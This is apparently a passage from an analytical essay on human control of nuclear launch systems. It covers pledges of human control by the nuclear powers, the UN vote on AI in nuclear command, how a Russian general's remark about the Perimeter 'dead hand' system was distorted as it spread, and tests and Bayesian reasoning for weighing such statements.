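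Even asking China about its nuclear forces can cause alarm. At unofficial talks, American participants asked how China would respond if conventional weapons hit those forces. According to the Carnegie paper, they mainly wanted to understand how firm the no-first-use pledge was, but some Chinese participants took the question as a veiled threat. Questions about what happens when Beijing loses contact with its missile units could easily sound like preparation for an attack.

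Critics of China's secrecy usually reply that it makes other countries plan for the worst. NIPP (2024), an American defence think tank, complains that Chinese officials offer too little detail for confidence in any assessment of their nuclear thinking. Wu himself gives an example of how secrecy can lead to exaggeration. In the early 2010s Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, and Viktor Yesin, the retired Russian general who later spoke about Perimeter, argued that China had thousands of warheads. Wu checked this against estimates that China had 1.8 tonnes of plutonium and 16 tonnes of enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead, that would be enough for 450 to 640 warheads, and he estimated that China had built only 200 to 300.

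China's secrecy has also led outsiders to underestimate its nuclear buildup. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade. It later estimated that the stockpile had roughly tripled by 2024. Both figures are American, and China has published no count to compare them with.

The worst-case problem is more immediate for nuclear command than for stockpile estimates. The Rocket Force commands both conventional and nuclear missiles, which have shared bases and some communications. In a war, American forces might attack the conventional missiles' command links and damage nuclear links by mistake. Leaders in Beijing could then believe that an attack on their nuclear forces had begun. Cunningham thinks the two networks have grown more separate over time, but adds that this is hard to confirm from public sources. China could lower the danger by telling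 the United States which links carry nuclear orders, but that information would also help American planners disable its nuclear force.

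## Are promises to keep humans in control better evidence than threats?

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised, in some form, that people will control their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and describes "a broad but loose consensus". These promises are meant to calm foreign observers and boasts about automatic retaliation are meant to frighten them, but an outsider can test both by asking whether a government would have said the same thing if the statement were false.

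### What each government promised

| Date | Government | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however it uses AI |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | They will keep "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
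| November 2025 | China | Human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility", and "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control |
| Spring 2026 | Russia | It ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | United States | It will keep a human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions |

Russia made its promise in its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a Strategic Simplicity newsletter article about the report, describes it as the first Russian statement of this kind known to its author. According to the report, the president decides on nuclear use and the highest military and political leaders keep strict control. The report calls this approach "an absolute constant" amid technological progress, though the passage does not mention artificial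 intelligence.

In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on military AI more generally, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. That objection suits a government that wants few constraints, but it is partly right. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions, and the promises in the table differ a good deal in what they cover.

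### What the wording leaves open

The Western pledge of 2022 is the broadest because it covers both "informing" a decision, which includes detecting and assessing an attack, and "executing" it, which includes sending the order. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself, and it affirms the need for human control but does not describe how either country's system works.

A government could therefore keep to the 2024 statement while automating its warning network, the advice its leaders receive and the transmission of their orders. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that Chinese scholars foresee software that screens warning data and suggests responses to commanders. Some also fear that an enemy could corrupt the data. A leader who saw false data and then chose from a machine's list of options would still control the decision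 in the statement's sense.

A state could also keep a promise of human control by giving a lieutenant, rather than the head of state, the authority to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

The table below applies three of the promises to five possible arrangements. The answers are interpretations, since no government has published its own.

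| Arrangement | Biden–Xi, 2024 | Western pledge, 2022 | Russia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues the attack warning with no human check | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Software recommends a response and a leader approves it | Allowed | Allowed if people also help to prepare the advice | Allowed |
| An officer launches on authority granted in advance | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
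| Leaders switch on a backup system, then an officer must act | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Leaders switch on a backup system, then software launches | Disputable | Forbidden | Disputable |

A semi-automatic Perimeter, in which an officer in a bunker takes the last step, would thus satisfy Russia's promise, because the leadership controls whether the system is on and human judgment is decisive at the end. Even the "automatic retaliatory strike" that Khalin, the retired general, described in 2026 could arguably satisfy it if only the top leaders can activate that mode. His article and the NPT report from the same year sound contradictory, but both could be true.

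Another sentence in the Russian report could mislead if read too literally. It says that control over Russian nuclear weapons "is not transferred to anyone". The sentence is about Russian weapons in Belarus, and it answers the charge that Russia had broken the NPT by giving another state control of them. Its wording would also rule out handing launch authority to a duty officer after Moscow has been destroyed, but the drafters may not have been thinking about Perimeter.

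Chinese officials also use "human control" loosely. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quote a July 2022 Chinese working paper on autonomous weapons, which says that acceptable weapons could have "a high degree of autonomy" while remaining "always under human control". The working paper shows that Chinese diplomats see no conflict between extensive automation and human control, though it does not deal specifically with nuclear command.

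### A vote that no nuclear power supported

In October 2025 Mexico introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report on them voluntarily. Mexico's delegate said the resolution would create no new process and need no money (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

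The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

In the *Explanation of vote* (2025) that France delivered on behalf of all three Western powers, they complained that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the next sentence they repeated their own commitment to human control. Russia and China gave separate explanations. Russia had already expressed its dislike of undefined terms about human control, and the request to publish national policies fits poorly with China's general view of nuclear transparency, but neither point proves why they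 voted as they did.

The voting details make it even harder to infer anything about automation. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on only two paragraphs. One described the technical flaws of AI, such as hallucinations, and passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The other put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda and passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. Delegates never voted separately on the demand for human control, so a government could have supported that demand but opposed the resolution for another reason.

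Washington and Moscow also object to UN regulation of military AI more broadly. Both voted against a wider resolution in 2025, although the United States had supported a similar one the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American complaint that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained, according to the United Nations. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The Russian technology site CNews reports that this resolution expressly excludes military uses.

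An abstention can be weak evidence of a state's position, as India's case shows. In October 2026 its delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

To agree on what the promises mean, the nuclear powers would have to talk to each other. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major ones on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. The NPT conference had ended in May without consensus. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could take up the subject, but agreeing to discuss AI in general doesn't commit either side to discussing nuclear command. At the Security Council that month, the American representative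 rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation.

### Why governments promise, and why they refuse

A promise of human control can reassure nervous rivals, but it can also improve a government's reputation. Russia made its promise in a report that, according to Strategic Simplicity, presents Russia as the responsible party in arms control and the United States as the destructive one.

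Promises can also put pressure on rivals. Before China had joined any such statement, Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, said that Washington had made a clear commitment to human control and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. The United States gave up little by promising what it said was already its practice, and it made the others' silence look suspicious. The American promise may still be true, but the United States would have had reason to make it even if it weren't.

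Governments that refuse to promise can have equally ordinary reasons. They may want to keep every detail of their command system secret, or to hold back a promise until they get something in return. Russia argues in its NPT report that measures to reduce nuclear risk depend on the wider security situation, which leaves room for that kind of bargaining. A government may also want to preserve a threat. If Russia said plainly that Perimeter cannot launch without an officer, it would undermine hints like Medvedev's.

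Sometimes a government had no chance to agree. The United States, China, Britain and France signed a broad statement at an international conference on military AI, but Russia did not. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reports that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

A government's refusal to commit to human control therefore does not prove that it has automated nuclear launch. The United States, Britain and France have made the most detailed pledges of human control, yet they joined Russia in voting against a resolution that demanded it. Russia's own behaviour supports the same conclusion, since it apparently first made such a promise in 2026, and no reported change to Perimeter explains the shift.

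### Which would be riskier to fake?

A false promise of human control is somewhat easier to expose than a false boast of automatic retaliation. A genuine design document or a well-placed defector could discredit the promise by revealing an automatic launch mode. An investigator could expose the boast only by showing that no such mode exists anywhere in the command system, which is much harder.

The penalty for being caught in a lie also depends on whether the lie was a promise or a threat. A government that promised human control but was caught with a secret automatic system would embarrass itself before the many non-nuclear states that want human control, and might alarm its rivals. But it would also gain some of the deterrent effect it had kept hidden. A government caught falsely claiming to have an automatic system would lose the deterrent effect of that claim and reveal a weakness.

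This advantage disappears if the promise is too vague to break. A leaked manual describing Perimeter's sensors, its bunker and even an automatic mode would not clearly contradict "decisive human involvement and judgment". A more specific promise would be that no equipment can send a launch order unless a person acts after sensors have detected an attack. Neither Russia nor China has made a promise that specific.

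Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that a country's system can launch without a human decision. She thinks a government would make a vague promise of human control with probability 0.4 if it had such a system and 0.5 if it did not. Her estimate falls to about 26% if the government makes the promise and rises to about 34% if it doesn't. For a more precise promise, she might put the probabilities at 0.1 and 0.4, and hearing it would lower her estimate from 30% to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a statement's exact words matter more than whether it sounds peaceful or threatening.

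Promises made in countries with independent watchdogs deserve somewhat more weight. In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear orders, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress controls budgets and can question officials, so a president who secretly automated launch would risk discovery. The law still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the advocacy group Encode. Neither Russia nor China has a legislature likely to expose a breach.

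### Could anyone verify human control?

The proposals before governments would produce more disclosure but little verification. The UN resolution asks for published policies and voluntary reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, delegates at UN talks in Geneva in June 2026 discussed possible responses to military AI in general, including a binding ban on its use in targeting, information exchanges and a voluntary pledge. Outsiders who read all the policies and reports might still not know whether a launch network needs a person to authorize a launch.

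No nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command posts and communication links, and even if one did, the inspectors could not rule out a hidden automatic mode.

A physical barrier to automatic launch would be easier to check. China, for example, has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, and inspectors could check for this by examining a sample of missiles, without seeing any software. But a country that relies on rapid launch would have to change how it operates its forces to adopt this practice, and the assurance would last only until a crisis.

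### Do unverifiable promises bind anyone?

A promise can plausibly matter even if no foreigner can check it. Engineers who write requirements, officers who draft procedures and budget officials who decide what to fund can all cite a president's public commitment when they argue against a proposal for automatic launch. Anyone who wants such a system then has to persuade leaders to abandon a stated policy as well as pay for the system. The American pledge of 2022 gained a counterpart in law within about two years, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in 2026, so it has outlasted the government that made it.

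Critics can reply that the United States was already keeping humans in control, so it is hard to tell whether the promise changed anything. A secret programme may also be exempt from ordinary review, and a leader who can make a promise without anyone else's approval can usually abandon it the same way. Because the wording is vague, an engineer told to preserve "human control" could comply by adding one button at the end of an automated process, even if the officer who presses it has two minutes to decide and no independent information.

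In a 1985 memorandum, Belyakov complained that Soviet planners were neglecting full automation. Moscow had then made no public promise about Perimeter and had not even admitted that it existed, so the planners had their own reasons to keep a person in the system. Such a promise might have strengthened their position. It would be most useful now if Russian planners disagree about how much to automate and those who favour human control can cite the NPT report. No public evidence shows whether they disagree.

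## How does one doubtful statement spread, and how should the statements be weighed?

Most people read about a Russian boast or a Chinese promise in an article rather than in the original, and the article's writer may have relied on another article. A 2018 interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, shows what can happen to a remark about Perimeter as it passes from one article to another.

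### From one interview to many headlines

The Russian weekly Zvezda published the interview on 8 November 2018. The interviewer raised Perimeter, asking whether Russia would have time to respond if American missiles in Europe could arrive in two or three minutes, and whether Perimeter, the last hope in that case, had been "disassembled for parts". Yesin answered that the system was working and had even been improved, but that Russia could then launch only the missiles that survived the first strike. Because he was answering a question, the remark looks less like a planned signal, although interviewers and guests sometimes agree on questions beforehand. He did not say what had improved or whether a person had to act before a launch.

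The Russian news agency Interfax reported the interview the next day. Its editors put "modernized" in the headline and added background that called Perimeter an "automated" command and control system. Few foreign readers would know how loosely Russian officers use the word "automated." *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post that translated the report, noted that Yesin had not mentioned sensors or explained how the system is switched on.

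Two weeks later a TASS reporter asked Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, about experts who called the system ineffective. Yesin's gloomy remark about surviving missiles may have prompted the question. In TASS's *Diplomat describes Russia's nuclear arms control system as effective and secure* (2018), Ryabkov replies that the system is effective and highly secure, and that nobody can disclose its "usage algorithms". The editors' subheading adds that it can respond "automatically", a word that appears in none of his quoted remarks.

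Michael Peck brought the interview to American readers on 12 December in The National Interest's *Russia's "Dead Hand" Nuclear Doomsday Weapon is Back* (2018). Peck quoted Yesin's answer and admitted that it was unclear what "improved", or even "functioning", meant. He also quoted David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* describes duty officers in a bunker who could launch the command rockets. But near the start of the article, Peck wrote that the Cold War system would launch missiles "without the need for a human to push the button", and that it might be "back and deadlier than ever". Anyone who read only the first few paragraphs would not have learned about the officers. Yesin's answer also did not support "deadlier", since he had warned that few missiles would be left to launch.

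The National Interest ran the piece again on 8 January 2019 as *Meet "Dead Hand"*, and a blogger copied it the same day. The website Warrior Maven later published the piece under a third headline, Peck's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, with a note that it had first appeared "several months ago". Every version dated the interview to "last month". A reader who saw all three could have concluded that Yesin had spoken about Perimeter three times.

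The remark may even have been translated back into Russian. Military Review's *Return of the "Dead Hand"*, which reads like a machine translation from Russian, retells Peck's article at length. Its writer acknowledges that accounts of Perimeter's autonomy conflict, but ends by citing The National Interest for the view that foreigners should worry because Russia has begun to discuss the system in public, though the discussion that worried Peck was Yesin's answer to one question.

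| Version | What it added | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interfax, 9 November 2018 | "Modernized" and "automated" | The question about whether Perimeter still existed |
| TASS, 23 November 2018 | "Automatically" | The names of the experts it was asking about |
| Peck, 12 December 2018 | "Deadlier than ever", and a false claim that Yesin had commanded the missile forces | His actual post, chief of their main staff |
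| Reprints, 2019 | New headlines | The real date of the interview |
| Military Review, undated | American concern as a further reason for concern | Yesin's wording, with "improved" now "modernized" |

The claim that Perimeter runs on artificial intelligence came from a different source than Yesin's interview. The 311 Institute's *Russia reportedly re-activates autonomous "Deadhand" AI, plugs it into nuclear arsenal* takes it from Alexander Khrolenko, a reporter for the state news agency RIA Novosti, who described AI software that decides to retaliate if it can reach neither the General Staff nor Kazbek, the network that carries the leaders' permission to launch. Khrolenko was writing sixty years after a Soviet missile test of August 1957, so his account dates from about 2017, a year before the interview. The 311 Institute's writer warned that Russian propaganda made it hard to be certain.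 Even so, someone who read this article alongside Peck's could easily conclude that a Russian general had confirmed an AI launch system. Esina also wrote in Rossiyskaya Gazeta in 2026, without giving a source, that AI makes the decision. If she took the claim from Khrolenko, the two articles are one piece of evidence.

According to *Dead Hand and Skyfall now*, a November 2025 article in the Indian magazine Organiser, Perimeter can launch a "preemptive nuclear strike" when it detects seismic, radiation and atmospheric signals. Those signals come from nuclear explosions, so a strike that waits for them cannot be pre-emptive. Yesin had discussed both pre-emption and Perimeter in 2018, and somebody may have merged the two subjects, though the mistake could have other origins.

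### Counting one witness five times

Suppose an analyst thinks it 30% likely that Russia's system can launch without a human decision. She then reads five articles based on Yesin's interview and treats each as a separate boast with the likelihood ratio of 4/3 used earlier. Her starting odds are 3/7, so her calculation is

3/7 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 1.81, or a probability of about 64%

But there was only one interview, so she should have multiplied once, which gives the earlier figure of about 36%.

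The ratios can be multiplied only if each report adds evidence that the earlier ones did not. Once Yesin had spoken, an editor had the same reason to reprint Peck's article whether or not Perimeter could launch by itself, because the story attracts readers, so each reprint has a ratio of 1. A reporter who telephoned a second general would have added some new evidence, but if that general had read the interview, his boast would count for less than an independent one.

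Even 36% is too high an estimate to base on Yesin's remark. The ratio of 4/3 was for a government that announces automatic launch. Yesin said only that Perimeter worked and had been improved. He could have said the same about a system that waits for an officer, so the estimate should stay close to 30%.

Changes in wording can mislead the analyst more than repetition does. If she reads only the subheading of the January reprint, she may think a former commander has announced a launch system that needs no human. If she also believes such men rarely bluff, and gives the statement a likelihood ratio of 8, that single article raises her estimate to 77%.

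Shared mistakes are a useful sign of copying, because two writers working independently are much less likely to make the same error than to report the same fact correctly.

### The call for an American dead hand

One of Peck's errors reappeared in August 2019 in an argument about American policy. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. The president would choose responses in advance, and the software would detect an attack, select a matching response and direct the forces.

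Lowther and McGiffin's case depended on warning times getting shorter. A submarine-launched ballistic missile gives about 15 minutes' warning, and an engineer they quoted thought a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six minutes to reach its target. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command network before anyone detected them. Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives: building forces that could absorb a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed an enemy was about to strike, and placing missiles near an adversary's borders to push it into negotiations. They conceded that artificial intelligence had failed many times and said the choice among these options was not their primary concern.

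They took their title and a precedent from Perimeter. They wrote that Yesin, in a "recent interview" that was by then nine months old, had described the system as improved and functioning. Like Peck, they mistakenly said that Yesin had commanded Russia's missile forces. This suggests that they found the remark in Peck's article or a copy of it, although both could have taken the mistake from somewhere else. Their argument about warning time does not depend on Yesin's remark.

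Perimeter is also a weaker precedent than the title implies. Lowther and McGiffin said that their system would differ significantly from it, because theirs would determine the response from its own assessment of an incoming attack. If the former Soviet officers are right about the bunker, Soviet planners feared decapitation and still left the last step to a person. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that a president who selects responses in advance has also made a human decision. But the president would make that decision before knowing whether the warning was genuine, and an officer like Petrov could not correct it afterwards.

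Critics of Lowther and McGiffin concentrated on the threat and the technology. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. He added that the Poseidon torpedo cannot reach an air base in Nebraska, and that Soviet submarines could already threaten Washington with cruise missiles during the Cold War. O'Brien favoured using software to sort intelligence, because analysts can miss connections. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. He did not trust software to decide on a launch, because an enemy would feed it false data before a war and destroy its sensors once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned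 a computer that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien pointed out that Go players always know which pieces are on the board. Instead of automating the launch decision, he preferred mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, or letters telling submarine captains what to do if the government was gone.

Michael Horowitz, interviewed by Field for *Strangelove redux* (2019), added that no country has ever fought a nuclear missile war, so developers would have to train warning software entirely on simulated data. He also feared that a future Petrov might defer to the machine, or that no human would be in Petrov's position. Field describes an experiment in which pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroboration, but trusted one in a simulator and afterwards wrongly remembered corroboration. Horowitz thought the United States could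 tolerate shorter warning because it could still retaliate after an attack. Lowther and McGiffin objected to relying on a second strike because many Americans would already have died in the enemy's first strike. The defence analyst Peter Singer, quoted by Motherboard, was most alarmed by their article's idea of letting a president strike first on the basis of intelligence.

Nobody examined the remark attributed to Yesin in these replies. That is understandable, since the proposal hardly depended on it, but it means a claim can circulate through a serious debate unchecked. Air University, the US Air Force's educational institution, also reposted the article as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which put the claim on an official website.

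About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They now proposed a system with two modes. In manual mode, it would show the president the response he had chosen in peacetime for the scenario most like the current one. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary he had done so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors had detected, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

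Perimeter plays a larger part in this second article, where Lowther and McGiffin write that an American dead hand "would serve a similar purpose". They write that a loss of contact with the leadership "leads to the launch" of the command rockets, but do not mention the duty officers or the sensors that look for nuclear explosions. A policymaker who relied on this summary would think that Moscow had already automated the step that Washington was being asked to automate.

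The proposal has not become American policy. Futurism reports that an official told Politico the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons. However, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said there seemed to be no standing Pentagon guidance on AI in nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2019 article only to show that some scholars want an American dead hand, and the article supports that claim. They describe the original Soviet system as semiautonomous.

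### Six tests and how to cheat them

Once a reader has found the original statement, six tests can help them judge how likely the speaker would have been to make it if it were false.

- Access: could the speaker know? Yesin had left the missile forces' main staff 22 years before his interview, so he may have known little about recent changes. Serving officials know more, but they also have more to hide, and a government that plans to deceive will choose someone with an impressive career.
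- Audience: whom did the speaker want to reach? Officials tend to be franker with colleagues than with enemies. However, Russian officers know that foreigners read their journals, and a government can forge an internal memorandum and leak it.
- Cost of being caught: what would a lie lead to? A false treaty declaration could wreck an agreement if inspectors exposed it. The test is weak where exposure is unlikely, as with a hint.
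- Checkable detail: can anyone verify part of the statement? Timoshenko, the retired colonel who wrote that Perimeter decided independently, dated a New York Times report on it to 3 October 1993. The newspaper published it on 8 October. The slip does not refute his account of the machine, but it shows that precise details can be wrong. A careful deceiver would get such details right so that readers trusted the part they could not check.
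- Interest: does the statement hurt the speaker's own cause? Admissions of weakness are usually more believable than boasts, but outsiders can misjudge what the cause is. Yesin's admission that few missiles would survive helped his argument for striking first. A deceiver may also admit a small weakness in order to be believed about something larger.
- Timing: what had just happened? A technical milestone suggests a report and a quarrel suggests a signal, but a patient government can wait for a suitable milestone. Readers also need the date of the original, which reprints can hide.

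The next table applies these tests to two Russian statements, China's silence about its nuclear command, and the statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made about human control.

| Test | Karakaev, 2011 | Medvedev, 2025 | China's silence | Biden–Xi, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Very good, as commander of the missile forces | Probably good, as a former president | No speaker to assess | Very good for each president's own system, poor for the other's |
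| Audience | Russian newspaper readers, and probably Washington | Trump and Telegram readers | Mainly foreign militaries | Each other and non-nuclear governments |
| Cost of being caught | Moderate for a lie about the rockets | Almost none, because he only hinted | None, since silence cannot be false | Some embarrassment, but the wording is hard to break |
| Checkable detail | Command rockets, partly through treaty data | None | None | None about either system |
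| Against interest | Slightly, as he passed up a chance to claim automation | No | No, if secrecy protects the force | Slightly, as it makes an automatic threat harder to use |
| Timing | During a dispute over missile defence | Just after Trump's warning to him | Too constant to be informative | Near the end of Biden's term, with no known technical change |
| What it supports | Perimeter was in service and could relay orders | Nothing about how Perimeter works | Nothing about automation either way | Weakly, that neither government wants a machine to decide |

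Adding these results into a score would be a mistake. The tests overlap, since a vague statement is both hard to check and low-risk for the speaker. A speaker can also pass the tests on one point and not on another. Karakaev, for example, is a good witness that Perimeter was on duty, but he did not address who decides.

The tests are least useful for interpreting silence, because they depend on what a speaker knew and wanted at a particular moment, and a policy of saying nothing is not tied to one.

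### The price of believing nobody

Yesin's remark was probably true, even though it spread through a flawed article. Peck's article had a lurid headline, misstated the general's job and kept reappearing as if it were new, but it accurately reported that a well-informed Russian had called Perimeter functional and improved. Procurement records that journalists later collected show large orders for the command bunker in the Urals from that same year, so a reader who dismissed the article because of its headline would have missed a real modernisation.

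Dismissing every statement as propaganda can also leave an analyst's estimate too low. Suppose she starts at 30% and hears from five well-placed people who have not copied or coordinated with one another, and each statement deserves a likelihood ratio of 4/3. Her estimate should rise to 64%, but it stays at 30% if she dismisses them all. To find out whether she has five independent sources or only one, she has to trace each statement to its origin.

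Distrusting a statement is also different from believing its opposite. If the analyst decides that the Biden–Xi statement is worthless as evidence, it should not change her estimate of how likely China is to have an automatic launch system. She should raise that estimate because of the statement only if she has reason to think that governments with such a system are more likely than others to promise human control.
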